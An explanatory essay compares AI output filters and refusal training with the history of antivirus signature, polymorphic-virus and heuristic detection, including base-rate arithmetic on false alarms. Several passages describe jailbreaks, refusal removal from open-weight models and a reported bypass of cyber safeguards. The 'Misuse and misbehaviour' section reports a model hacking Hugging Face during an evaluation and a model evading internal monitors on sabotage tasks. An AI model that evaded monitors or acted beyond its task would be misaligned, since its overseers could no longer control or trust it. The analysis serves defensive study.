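# Output filters and trained-in safety in AI, compared with the history of antivirus software

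## Two ways to stop an AI model from causing harm

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies sell access to models that can explain a disease, repair software or help plan an experiment, and the same abilities can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have two main ways to prevent this. They can add a separate program, called an output filter or output classifier, that checks what the model writes and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Or they can train the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests or never learns what it would need to answer them.

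Most large developers do both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, lists trained refusals and output monitoring among the most common safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the combination as defence in depth, meaning that developers add safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards to limit the damage when one fails. Antivirus developers took the external approach about forty years ago, and their long record shows how detectors fare against people trying to evade them.

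### How a guarded model works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filtering system built at the AI company Anthropic. An input classifier checks each prompt before the model writes anything, and the system refuses at once if the prompt looks dangerous. Otherwise the model starts its answer, and at every token an output classifier estimates, from the text so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When that estimate passes a fixed threshold, the system stops the answer, even in mid-sentence. Chat products show text to the user as the model produces it, so a filter that waited for the complete answer would either delay the text or act after the user had seen it.

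Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples. The examples were based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. This is already quite different from checking text against a list of banned words. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such guardrails, concludes that classifiers capture more complex patterns than fixed rules do and cope better with unfamiliar attacks.

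The software around the classifier matters too. One participant in Anthropic's tests seemed to have defeated the whole system, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text.

An answer can look innocent alone and harmful beside the question that prompted it. For that reason Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the prompt. Their first version cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so they looked for something cheap to put in front of it and settled on a linear probe. As a model works out its next token, its layers produce long lists of numbers, the activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

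p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at the current token, W and b are weights and a constant that the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A running average over recent tokens keeps one odd token from triggering a flag.

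In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system refuses only if a weighted combination of the two scores is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe is a borderline case because it reads the inside of the model, but it still counts as a filter because removing it would not change the model's own behaviour.

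A filter can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted. A developer can therefore loosen a filter for some customers without changing the model.

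### A model that will not, and a model that cannot

In refusal training, developers take a model already trained on an enormous collection of text and train it further to decline harmful requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine everything it writes. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, so there is no separate program to remove.

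The dangerous knowledge, however, is still in the model. Sharma and colleagues used this to generate harmful examples for their classifiers with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to be useful but not to avoid harm. An outsider can try to get similar output with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research according to which later training typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training can bring them back.

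That weakness is most serious in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from these models, and that users can disable any additional monitoring. Both the filter and the trained-in safety therefore remain only if the user chooses to keep them.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is a different sort of protection. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology (biology that serves both medicine and weapons) from the training data and trained models from scratch on what remained. This is usually called data filtering, but "training-data removal" is harder to confuse with output filters because it makes clear that the work happens before the model exists. Unlike a model that has the knowledge but declines to share it, a model that never saw the material cannot give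 it from memory, so a clever prompt can extract little. However, the researchers also found that the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

### The comparison with antivirus software

A virus scanner and an output filter both inspect material that something else produced and must quickly decide whether to let it through. Early scanners looked for signatures, which are fixed patterns of bytes from known viruses, and virus writers responded with viruses that changed their form. For AI, this raises the questions of whether an adversary who adapts always defeats an external detector, and whether building safety into the model avoids the same problem.

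A classifier that has learned from many examples may not fail the way a list of signatures does. It is also not obvious that training escapes the race between attackers and defenders. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) argues that current safety training is a cat-and-mouse game like those in cybersecurity, in which developers patch one jailbreak and leave many similar ones open. If that is right, moving a protection from a filter into the weights would gain less than it seems to, and the important distinction may be between a model that is disposed not to cause harm and one that lacks the knowledge to do so.

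### Detection rates, false alarms and rare events

Four terms are useful for comparing detectors. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, each of which is called a false positive. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags. The threshold is the score at which the detector flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

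Developers choose the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

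A better classifier can improve the tradeoff between blocking harm and allowing legitimate use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retraining cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Some errors will remain after any amount of retraining, because a harmless request and a harmful one can be identical. For example, makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

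There is a further difficulty, which has nothing to do with the quality of the classifier. Consider an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.05% of the harmless exchanges. But 0.05% of 9,999,900 is about 5,000. The filter therefore raises some 5,095 flags a day, of which 95 are correct: less than 2%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for such problems, gives the same result:

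P(harmful | flag) = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.019

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would hardly help, since the share of correct flags would still be just under 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise that share to about 16%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins. The example was a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusive record and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. With false alarms on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and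 Axelsson thought people would no longer care when the alarm went off.

The formula contains three quantities: how common harm is, how much of it the detector catches, and how often the detector wrongly flags harmless material. It applies equally to log records, files and conversations. Nearly all the files a virus scanner checks are clean, and nearly all the conversations an AI filter checks are harmless, so the usefulness of both tools depends heavily on their false-positive rates.

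The consequences of a false alarm do differ, because Axelsson had in mind a security officer who must investigate each alarm, whereas an output filter acts by itself. Users of the invented service would lose about one harmless answer in 2,000, and most of them would never notice. But a flag would be very weak evidence against a user. If every exchange came from a different user, a developer who banned everyone the filter flagged would ban more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

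Checking in two stages is appealing because it makes a low false-positive rate easier to reach. Suppose the invented service had a probe that passed 5.5% of its traffic, or 550,000 exchanges a day, to the separate classifier, including nearly all of the harmful ones. About 1 in 5,500 of the exchanges reaching the classifier would then be harmful, instead of 1 in 100,000. The classifier could wrongly flag almost 1% of the harmless exchanges it checked and still raise only 5,000 false alarms a day. The share of flags that were correct would be as small as before.

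Attackers who adapt make these problems worse. The detection rate of 95 in 100 holds for a particular set of attacks, and attackers are free to look for others. If they find some and the rate falls, the developer can lower the threshold to recover it, but the filter will then also flag more of the millions of innocent exchanges and may become too much of a nuisance to keep.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

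A model can cause harm by obeying a person with bad intentions, but it can also act badly of its own accord. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, covers both dangers when it refers to harmful cyber actions due to "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model's behaviour departs from what its developers and users intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI later wrote that retrospective tests indicated its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

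When a user tries to misuse a model, both a filter and the model's trained-in disposition can stop them. When the model itself is misaligned, its disposition has already failed, so a filter or other external check has to stop it, using text that the model wrote. OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever and monitoring an additional layer. In its tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when instructed to try. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, that limits both malicious users and the model itself, as long as neither can look the information up.

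In the antivirus comparison, a person writing prompts to misuse a model corresponds to the virus writer. If the model itself is misaligned, it corresponds to the malicious program, and the monitor resembles antivirus software that watches what a program does while it runs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new constitution could adapt their classifiers to misaligned models. However, the people who tested those classifiers were trying to extract weapons information from a model that was not itself trying to get past the classifiers, so the tests did not measure how well they would work against a misaligned model.

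## How mutating viruses defeated signature matching, 1984 to the 2010s

Fred Cohen, the computer scientist who named computer viruses in 1984, defined a virus as a program that can copy itself, in a "possibly evolved" form, into other programs. His definition covered viruses that change their form before anyone had released one. He also proved that no algorithm can tell viruses from harmless programs without error. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates the first outbreak to 1981 and the first antivirus programs, which searched files for signatures, to the late 1980s. Over the next 25 years, some virus writers learned to write viruses with no constant part for a signature to match, and others learned to produce new files faster than anyone could write signatures for them.

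### Why signatures worked at first

When a user started an infected program, an early virus ran first, copied itself into other files and then let the program run normally. All its copies were identical. According to *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), an analyst at an antivirus company took a sample of the virus, picked out a sequence of machine instructions that occurred in every infection and nowhere else, and added those bytes to the scanner's list. The scanner then searched each program on the computer for every sequence on the list. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, calls the first scanners "glorified string-searching programs".

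*Metamorphic Virus*, a survey by Konstantinou (2008), reports that sixteen bytes were usually enough to avoid false positives with the 16-bit viruses of that period. Sixteen bytes can take 2^128 different values (about 3.4 × 10^38), so a given sequence would almost never appear by chance in random data. But programs built with the same tools can share long stretches of code, so the analyst had to choose a passage found only in the virus to keep the false-positive rate extremely low.

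The first difficulty was speed, because the computers of the 1980s took a long time to search hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures. Antivirus developers noticed that most viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so they made scanners read less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners went straight to the entry point, the first instruction that runs when the program starts, and followed any jump from there. These shortcuts worked very well, but they relied on virus writers continuing to put their code in the usual places.

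Scanners could also detect viruses that had changed slightly. Konstantinou describes signatures with wildcards, positions where any byte would match, and an IBM method that accepted a fixed number of wrong bytes anywhere in the sequence. An analyst with several versions of a virus could look for one sequence common to them all.

This arrangement favoured the defenders. Once an analyst had produced a signature, it protected every customer against that virus from then on, and the virus writer had to write something new. The defenders also had plenty of time. In 1996 Symantec still posted its virus database online only once a month, according to its white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, also by Nachenberg.

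### Encrypted viruses

Virus writers responded by no longer spreading identical copies. Cascade, in 1988, was the first virus to encrypt its code. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the infected program starts. Most such viruses use a new key for each infection, so the scrambled body looks different every time. Nachenberg illustrates this by shifting letters along the alphabet. A shift of one turns "VIRUS" into "WJSVT", and a shift of two turns it into "XKTWU".

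The processor has to run the decryption routine, so the virus cannot encrypt that part, and in these viruses it was the same in every copy. Antivirus companies therefore took their signatures from it. The routines were usually distinctive, but they were also short, often with only 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and a shorter signature is more likely to match a harmless program. Several viruses could also use the same routine. The scanner would then report an infection without identifying the virus, and repairing a file requires knowing exactly what infected it.

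Scanners therefore added a second check, called x-raying, which exploited weak encryption. Suppose a virus encrypts its body by combining every byte with the same one-byte key. The antivirus company knows what the unencrypted body looks like, so the scanner can calculate the only possible key from the first encrypted byte and the first known byte. It then tests whether that key also decrypts the following bytes into the known body. If it does, the scanner has found and identified the virus. The method is slow when the scanner must try many positions in a file, but Nachenberg wrote in 1997 that encrypted viruses posed few problems.

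### Changing the decryption routine

Virus writers then began to vary the decryption routine itself. An oligomorphic virus has a limited number of different routines and uses one of them in each copy. The Whale virus of 1990 carried a few dozen. In the Symantec paper *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie count 96 patterns for the later Windows virus W95/Memorial. An antivirus company could have written 96 signatures, but most preferred to decrypt the body and look for a signature there. Some of the products that Ször and Ferrie tested still missed some copies of Memorial, because finding every form required a close analysis of the code that generated the routines. Collecting samples is not a reliable substitute for that analysis, especially if a virus changes its routine only occasionally, because an analyst's samples may then all look alike.

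A polymorphic virus goes further and writes a new decryption routine for each copy. Konstantinou names the 1990 virus 1260 as the first known example. It could reorder its useful instructions and scattered others with no effect among them. As a result, the longest byte sequence shared by all infected programs was three bytes. That was too short for a scanner to use as a signature. Three bytes can take about 16.8 million values, so any particular three-byte sequence would occur by chance about six times in 100 megabytes of random data.

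It takes surprisingly little variation to produce a large number of forms. Suppose a decryption routine has ten places, and at each place there are four equivalent ways to do the same job. The number of different routines is

4^10 = 1,048,576

At sixteen bytes each, signatures for every form of this one virus would take up almost 17 megabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary PC in 1990. Ten more places would raise the number of forms to 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion. Each added place multiplies the number of forms by four but adds only a fixed amount of work for the virus writer.

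But a scanner can catch the virus in the example without storing every form. It can store the four alternatives for each of the ten places, 40 entries in all, and accept any combination of them. The do-nothing instructions are harder to handle because they change the distances between the useful ones. A pattern loose enough to allow for any amount of filler may also match ordinary programs. The number of forms is therefore a poor measure of the defender's difficulty, which depends on how complicated a rule must be to match every form without also matching innocent files.

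Writing a polymorphic virus took skill, at least until a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which Konstantinou dates to 1991 and Symantec to 1992. It was a ready-made component, supplied with instructions, that other virus writers could attach to their own viruses. The decryption routines it produced had only one byte in common, and its position varied. Other engines followed, along with kits for building complete viruses.

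Ször and Ferrie recall tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some of the files infected through the Mutation Engine, occasionally as many as 10%. They point out that a 10% miss rate can grow to 100% on a single machine. Suppose every program on a computer is infected, and the owner replaces each file the scanner flags with a clean backup. The virus in the remaining tenth infects the clean files again, each time with a newly generated routine, and the scanner misses a tenth of these new infections too. After ten rounds, every file is still infected but the scanner misses about 65% of them, and after 22 rounds it misses about 90%.

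Antivirus companies first dealt with polymorphic viruses one at a time. An analyst studied how a mutation engine built its routines and wrote a program to recognise them, which could take days or months. These programs slowed the scanner, and they made mistakes because some of the generated routines closely resembled legitimate code. By 1996, researchers knew of about 50 mutation engines. Polymorphic viruses were still only about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses, and Symantec counted just 20 "in the wild", meaning in circulation among ordinary users. But two of those, One Half and Natas, were among the 20 most common viruses of any kind.

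### Generic decryption

Generic decryption exploits a weakness that all these viruses shared. Their decryption routines varied, but the body under the encryption never changed, so each virus always decrypted to the same code. The scanner lets the virus decrypt itself where it can do no damage, then searches the result for an ordinary signature. Beaucamps credits the idea to the antivirus developer Eugene Kaspersky in 1992. According to Nachenberg, several companies built it into their scanners in the mid-1990s.

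A scanner of this type combines an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor and memory; an ordinary signature scanner; and a control module that determines when to stop. The scanner loads a suspect program into the emulator and runs it from its entry point. If the program contains a polymorphic virus, the decryption routine soon begins to unscramble the virus's body and write it into the emulated memory. The scanner tracks which parts of this memory have changed and searches them for signatures at regular intervals. If it finds one, it reports the virus by name. If it finds nothing, the control module either lets the program run a little longer or stops it so the scanner can move on to the next file.

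Generic decryption made the number of possible decryption routines almost irrelevant. A virus whose engine could generate billions of billions of routines was no better protected than one whose engine could generate ten, as long as the routine finished its work inside the emulator. Stronger encryption did not help, because the virus supplied both the method and the key. The scanner also made fewer false identifications, because it matched the constant body instead of the changing routine. Nachenberg estimated that analysts could add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months, while a good mutation engine still took its author weeks or months to write. This gave defenders back the economic advantage for a few years.

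The difficult part was deciding when to stop emulating a file, because most files are clean and never produce a signature no matter how long they run. Nachenberg gives two extremes. Emulating each file for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but would take more than 17 days on a computer with 5,000 programs. Stopping after 15 instructions would be quick, but a virus could get past the scanner by starting with enough instructions that do nothing.

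Some scanners used rules of thumb to set the limit. In an example from Symantec's white paper, the scanner starts with a 10% estimated probability of infection and keeps going as long as the estimate is above zero. The estimate rises a little if the program calculates a value and then discards it, because ordinary programs rarely do this. It falls by five percentage points if the program runs 100 instructions without writing anything to memory, so the scanner stops after 200 instructions if the program does nothing else of note. Symantec warned in the paper that rules tuned to detect 500 viruses might miss ten of those after a change meant to catch five new ones. It was also advertising its alternative, Striker, which kept a separate profile of each known polymorphic virus and stopped as soon as a program's behaviour fitted none of them. This was faster, but it worked only for viruses that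 someone had already analysed.

Virus writers could also design a virus to avoid decrypting its body during the test. The white paper describes a hypothetical virus that decrypts itself only half the time, and another that waits for the user to press a certain key, which never happens in an emulator. Nachenberg describes a decryption routine that uses instructions specific to an older processor. Emulating every file on some 20 types of processor would have solved this but made the scanner too slow to use. Later, the Windows virus Bistro could run through millions of pointless instructions before doing anything suspicious.

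Most of these tricks also had drawbacks for the virus. One that decrypted itself in only one run out of 20 would get through 95% of single tests, but it would also spread much more slowly. Delay was a smaller drawback. Beaucamps notes that a scanner has to check many files without taking over the user's computer, while an attacker has no comparable time limit. A few extra seconds of computation matter little to a virus that runs on one machine, but a scanner that allowed for them would have to spend those seconds on every file it checked.

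### Metamorphic viruses

Generic decryption still needed a constant body to detect, which the next type of virus, the metamorphic virus, lacked. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own code each time it spreads, so each new copy does the same things with different instructions. It needs no encryption. Beaucamps dates the first examples to 1997. By then virus writers were moving from the older DOS operating system to Windows, where they had to relearn how to infect programs. Ször and Ferrie recount that the writers went back through encryption and polymorphism before they reached metamorphism.

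Some early metamorphic viruses were easier to detect than the number of their forms would suggest. BadBoy, a DOS virus, had eight blocks of code that it could put in any order, giving 8! = 40,320 arrangements. The Windows virus Ghost had ten blocks, giving 10! = 3,628,800. But the blocks stayed the same, so a scanner could find both viruses with ordinary search strings. Regswap, from 1998, kept its instructions in order and changed only which registers (small storage slots in the processor) they used, so signatures with wildcards in the right places could still match it.

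The Zperm family, from 2000, was a much more serious problem. It broke its code into pieces, moved them around, connected them with jumps, added filler and replaced some instructions with equivalent ones. Generic decryption works by running a polymorphic virus in an emulator until its complete, unchanging body appears in memory. Zperm never rebuilt a standard version of itself, so however accurately or long an emulator ran it, there was no fixed sequence to look for. Ször and Ferrie conclude that search strings cannot find the virus either in files or in memory.

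Zmist took apart the program it was infecting, inserted its own code among the existing instructions, and reassembled everything with corrected addresses. It left the entry point alone, so scanners that started there might never reach its code. When Zmist infected a file in encrypted form, it made one section of the program take up at least 32 kilobytes more in memory without changing that section's size on disk. Scanners could check for this difference, but some legitimate compressed programs have it too, so the test produced false positives.

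Antivirus researchers could still detect metamorphic viruses, but they had to look for something more abstract than a sequence of bytes. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) explains how this could work for Simile, a virus from 2002 also known as Etap and MetaPHOR. Before writing a new copy, Simile simplified its own code, because otherwise each generation would have been longer than the last. Then it rearranged the simplified code and expanded it again. A scanner could perform the same simplification, replacing groups of two or three instructions with shorter equivalents until different copies looked alike. Fiñones and Fernandez considered this the best answer to Simile but very hard to implement. Searching for strings or watching for typical behaviour was easier, but could miss copies and raise false alarms.

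Even successful detection could make scanners too slow. Ször and Ferrie warned that detecting a single virus, one that existed only in researchers' collections, might slow a scanner by 5–15%. Ten such viruses, each adding 10% to the original scanning time, would double it, and no company could keep this up for thousands of viruses.

Konstantinou wrote in 2008 that no real metamorphic virus had appeared in the wild since Simile. A good metamorphic engine was extremely hard to write, and Beaucamps observes that many metamorphic viruses were so full of bugs that they were easy to find and stop. A sufficiently skilled author could use metamorphism to defeat signatures completely, but most attackers found easier ways to get past them.

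### A new file for every victim

By the mid-2000s, people were writing malware to make money. Konstantinou cites figures from the security company Sophos that Trojan horses, malicious programs that pose as something useful and do not copy themselves, made up about 80% of the malware it detected in 2006. A virus that spreads by itself has to carry its mutation engine, so an analyst who catches one copy can study the engine. Attackers distribute Trojan horses themselves, for example as downloads or email attachments, so the code that changes a Trojan horse's form can stay on the attacker's server. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2012) calls this technique server-side polymorphism and describes how it lets attackers give almost every potential victim a unique version of the file. One Trojan horse that used it, Bredolab, accounted for about 35 million potential attacks by email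 in 2011, many with attachments disguised as invoices or receipts.

Attackers often made the new versions with packers. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it when it runs, much as an encrypted virus does. Legitimate software companies use packers too, so a scanner can't block every packed file. Generic decryption works in principle on packed malware, since the original program is still inside, but criminals could test beforehand whether it worked. Krebs on Security (2014), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes "crypting" services that scanned a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market and kept re-encrypting it until none detected it. Some services automated the whole process. Krebs considered them the main reason antivirus software would probably miss a malicious attachment in the first 12 to 24 hours after criminals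 sent it out.

The attackers could do this because anyone could buy an antivirus product and test against it in private. A filter on an AI developer's servers is less exposed, because attackers have to send their attempts to the developer to find out what gets through.

Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious file to 100,000 computers, and the signature arrives after the first 1,000 have received it. The signature can protect at most the other 99,000, or 99% of them. If the attacker instead sends a different file to each computer, the signatures protect no one, because nobody can write a signature for a file until it has turned up somewhere, and each file turns up only once. Writing signatures faster makes no difference. Only a signature broad enough to cover files the analyst has not yet seen would help, and the attacker has already checked the new files against existing signatures.

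Antivirus companies' own figures show how hard they tried to keep up. Symantec created 624,000 new signatures in 2007, according to Computerwoche's *Malware boom targets Web surfers*. In 2008 it created more than 1.6 million, over 60% of all the signatures it had ever made, according to Help Net Security's *Threat report finds malicious activity continues to grow at a record pace*. That is more than 4,000 a day, far more than analysts could write by hand.

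The number of malicious files grew faster still. SecurityWeek reported Symantec's count of 286 million unique malicious programs in 2010, and NATO's *Cyberdefence, Key trends and Statistics* (2011) put the figure for 2011 at 403 million, or about 1.1 million a day. Silicon Republic put Symantec's output of signatures against web threats that year at nearly 15,000 a day. The two counts cover slightly different threats, but there appear to have been dozens of new files for each new signature. Most of the files were repackaged copies of a much smaller number of programs, which is why they were so easy to produce.

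Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) reports that about 96% of the malware files that its antivirus program detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. This is strong evidence that attackers were making files for individual victims, but the share of attacks that used a unique file could be much lower. For example, if 960 of 1,000 malicious files appear once and the other 40 appear on 1,000 computers each, the unique files account for only 960 of 40,960 encounters, or about 2%, and signatures for the other 40 would still be very useful. Microsoft's figure also leaves out any malware that its program failed to detect.

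In May 2014, Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus software "is dead". *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014) quotes him as adding, "We don't think of antivirus as a moneymaker in any way." Antivirus products still brought in 40% of Symantec's revenue, according to PBS. Dye estimated that the company's antivirus software caught just 45% of cyberattacks, The Independent reported in *'Antivirus is dead' says maker of Norton software suite*. He gave that figure in an interview about a change of business strategy, and it covered many sorts of attack, including some with no malicious file for a scanner to check. PBS also cited the Dutch security company RedSocks, which found that antivirus software had missed more than 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. The two figures measure different things, and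 neither company was a neutral judge, since both had other products to sell. But by either figure, antivirus software let a large share of attacks through.

Signature matching therefore failed for two reasons. The technical reason is that a virus can be written so that its copies share no fixed sequence of bytes, even while running. Zperm and Simile were written this way, although few people encountered them. The economic reason is that an attacker could make a new file at almost no cost and use it before a signature for it existed. This did far more damage and took little ingenuity. Many of the files contained old malware that an analyst would have recognised at once after unpacking it.

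Better analysis, such as reducing a program to its simplest form, helps with the technical problem. It does little about the economic problem unless it is also fast enough to run on every file and general enough to catch versions no one has seen before.

### What signatures still do well

Signatures are fast, and a well-chosen one almost never matches a harmless file. They remain a good way to block known malware that is still in circulation, including malware that is badly disguised or not disguised at all. Krebs, who called antivirus software antiquated, still thought it worth having for this reason. A signature can also identify a particular strain, so the user can find out what the malware does and how to remove it. But a signature can only detect malware that an analyst or an automated system has already examined, or something very similar. The Microsoft white paper that ITWeb reprinted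 makes this point and adds that traditional methods of producing signatures could not keep up with the volume of malware.

Signatures are now also used to spread another detector's verdict quickly. Microsoft describes a case from April 2017 in which a user downloaded a new version of the Spora ransomware, disguised as a font. The user's antivirus program had no signature for the file, but it flagged the file as suspicious, stopped it from running and queried Microsoft's servers. The servers requested a copy, and a machine-learning classifier there estimated a probability of more than 95% that the file was malicious. Within five seconds of receiving the copy, the servers had created a signature and sent it back. The signature then protected all of Microsoft's other customers against that file, but the first user was safe only because the program had blocked the file before a signature existed.

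## What heuristic and behavioural detection achieved, 1990s to 2026

The antivirus program that stopped the Spora file reacted to the file's suspicious features. Antivirus companies call this method heuristic detection and have worked on it since the 1990s. Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does while it runs. Both methods can catch malware that no analyst has seen, but they raise more false alarms than signatures do because harmless programs have many of the same features and behaviours.

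### Suspicious traits and suspicious actions

The simplest heuristic scanners read a file without running it. The patent *Dynamic heuristic method for detecting computer viruses*, filed in 1997, describes a scanner that looks for instructions viruses often use. If a program contains code that opens, reads and writes files, as well as the word "VIRUS", the scanner may report an unknown virus.

A scanner can combine such clues by scoring them. Suppose it gives a file 3 points for code that searches for other programs, 4 points for code that writes to them and 2 points for code that changes itself in memory, and reports any file that scores 7 or more. A virus that finds and infects other programs scores 7, but so does an installer that finds an old version of a program and updates it. With a threshold of 9, the scanner would no longer report the installer, but it would miss every virus that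 does not also change itself in memory.

Virus writers can get around these static heuristics by writing the same operation differently. To open a file under DOS, a program put certain values into the processor's registers and then called the operating system. It could load those values in any order, or calculate them indirectly, and a scanner would need a pattern for each variation.

A dynamic heuristic scanner runs a program in an emulator and checks the registers when the program makes the call to open a file. A virus can produce the register values in any way, but they must be correct by then or the file will not open. This is the main reason behaviour is harder to disguise than form. However its code is rewritten, ransomware has to read the victim's files and replace them with encrypted versions, and a password stealer has to obtain the password and send it somewhere. But a backup program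 also reads thousands of files, and a browser also reads stored passwords, so a detector needs more than one such action to identify malware.

The emulator also has to reach the suspicious action, and the delaying tricks that worked against generic decryption work here too. A virus may also infect only certain files. One example in the patent infects only files of at least 1,000 bytes whose names end in "EL", so a scanner that tests it with a file that doesn't meet both conditions detects nothing. The patent's method lets the program decrypt itself for up to about 30,000 instructions, then runs every substantial section of the suspicious region at least once, even if the virus's own conditions would have skipped it.

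An antivirus program that uses integrity checking records a fingerprint of every program while the computer is clean and reports any later change. It can catch an unknown virus without having to recognise suspicious code, but ordinary software updates also change programs. When the antivirus program cannot distinguish an update from an infection, it has to ask the user, who often cannot distinguish them either.

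### How well heuristics caught new malware

A detector's results on old malware are a poor measure of how well it catches new malware, because its makers may already have written signatures for the old samples. The Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives therefore ran retrospective tests. It stopped updating a set of antivirus products on a fixed date, collected malware that appeared afterwards, and tested the outdated products on it.

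Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) covers a test of 16 products frozen in early February 2009. Avira detected the most new malware by a clear margin, but the testers marked it down for false alarms and gave their top rating to products from Microsoft, Kaspersky and Eset. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) reports that the next round used more than 23,000 samples from a single week in August, and that eight of the 16 products earned the top rating.

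AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) also measured behavioural detection. The testers froze the products on 1 March 2012 and scanned 4,138 new malware variants that appeared at about the same time as, or within days of, the freeze. For the 11 products whose makers had asked for the behavioural test, they then ran every sample that the scan had missed. The computers had no internet connection, so the products could not consult their makers' servers. Some of the results were as follows:

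| Product | Caught by scanning | Caught by scanning or behaviour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo | 95% | not tested | 149 |
| Kaspersky | 90% | 97% | 9 |
| ESET | 87% | 87% | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 82% | 97% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 77% | not tested | 0 |
| PC Tools | 53% | 82% | 22 |
| AhnLab | 47% | not tested | 64 |

Heuristics caught much of the malware that signatures missed. Even the weakest scanner caught almost half of the new samples, and most caught more than three quarters. Qihoo's high detection rate came with many false alarms, but AhnLab had 64 false alarms and the lowest detection rate, so the quality of the rules mattered at least as much as their strictness.

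These figures somewhat overstate the products' performance. AV-Comparatives notes that the samples covered only about one day, which made the scores higher than in earlier tests. "Scanning" also includes generic signatures, which can match new variants of known malware, so the test does not measure heuristics alone.

Behavioural detection added 29 percentage points for PC Tools and nothing for four of the 11 products. Sometimes the behavioural component only displayed a warning, or removed a file the malware had created while the malware itself kept running. The testers preferred detection before a program starts, since malware that has started may already have done damage. For example, if ransomware encrypts 50 files a second and the detector needs five seconds to recognise the pattern, the user loses 250 files.

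### System calls on real computers

Most behavioural detectors watch a program on a live machine by recording its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Researchers initially reported excellent results with this method, but they had tested it on very few harmless programs.

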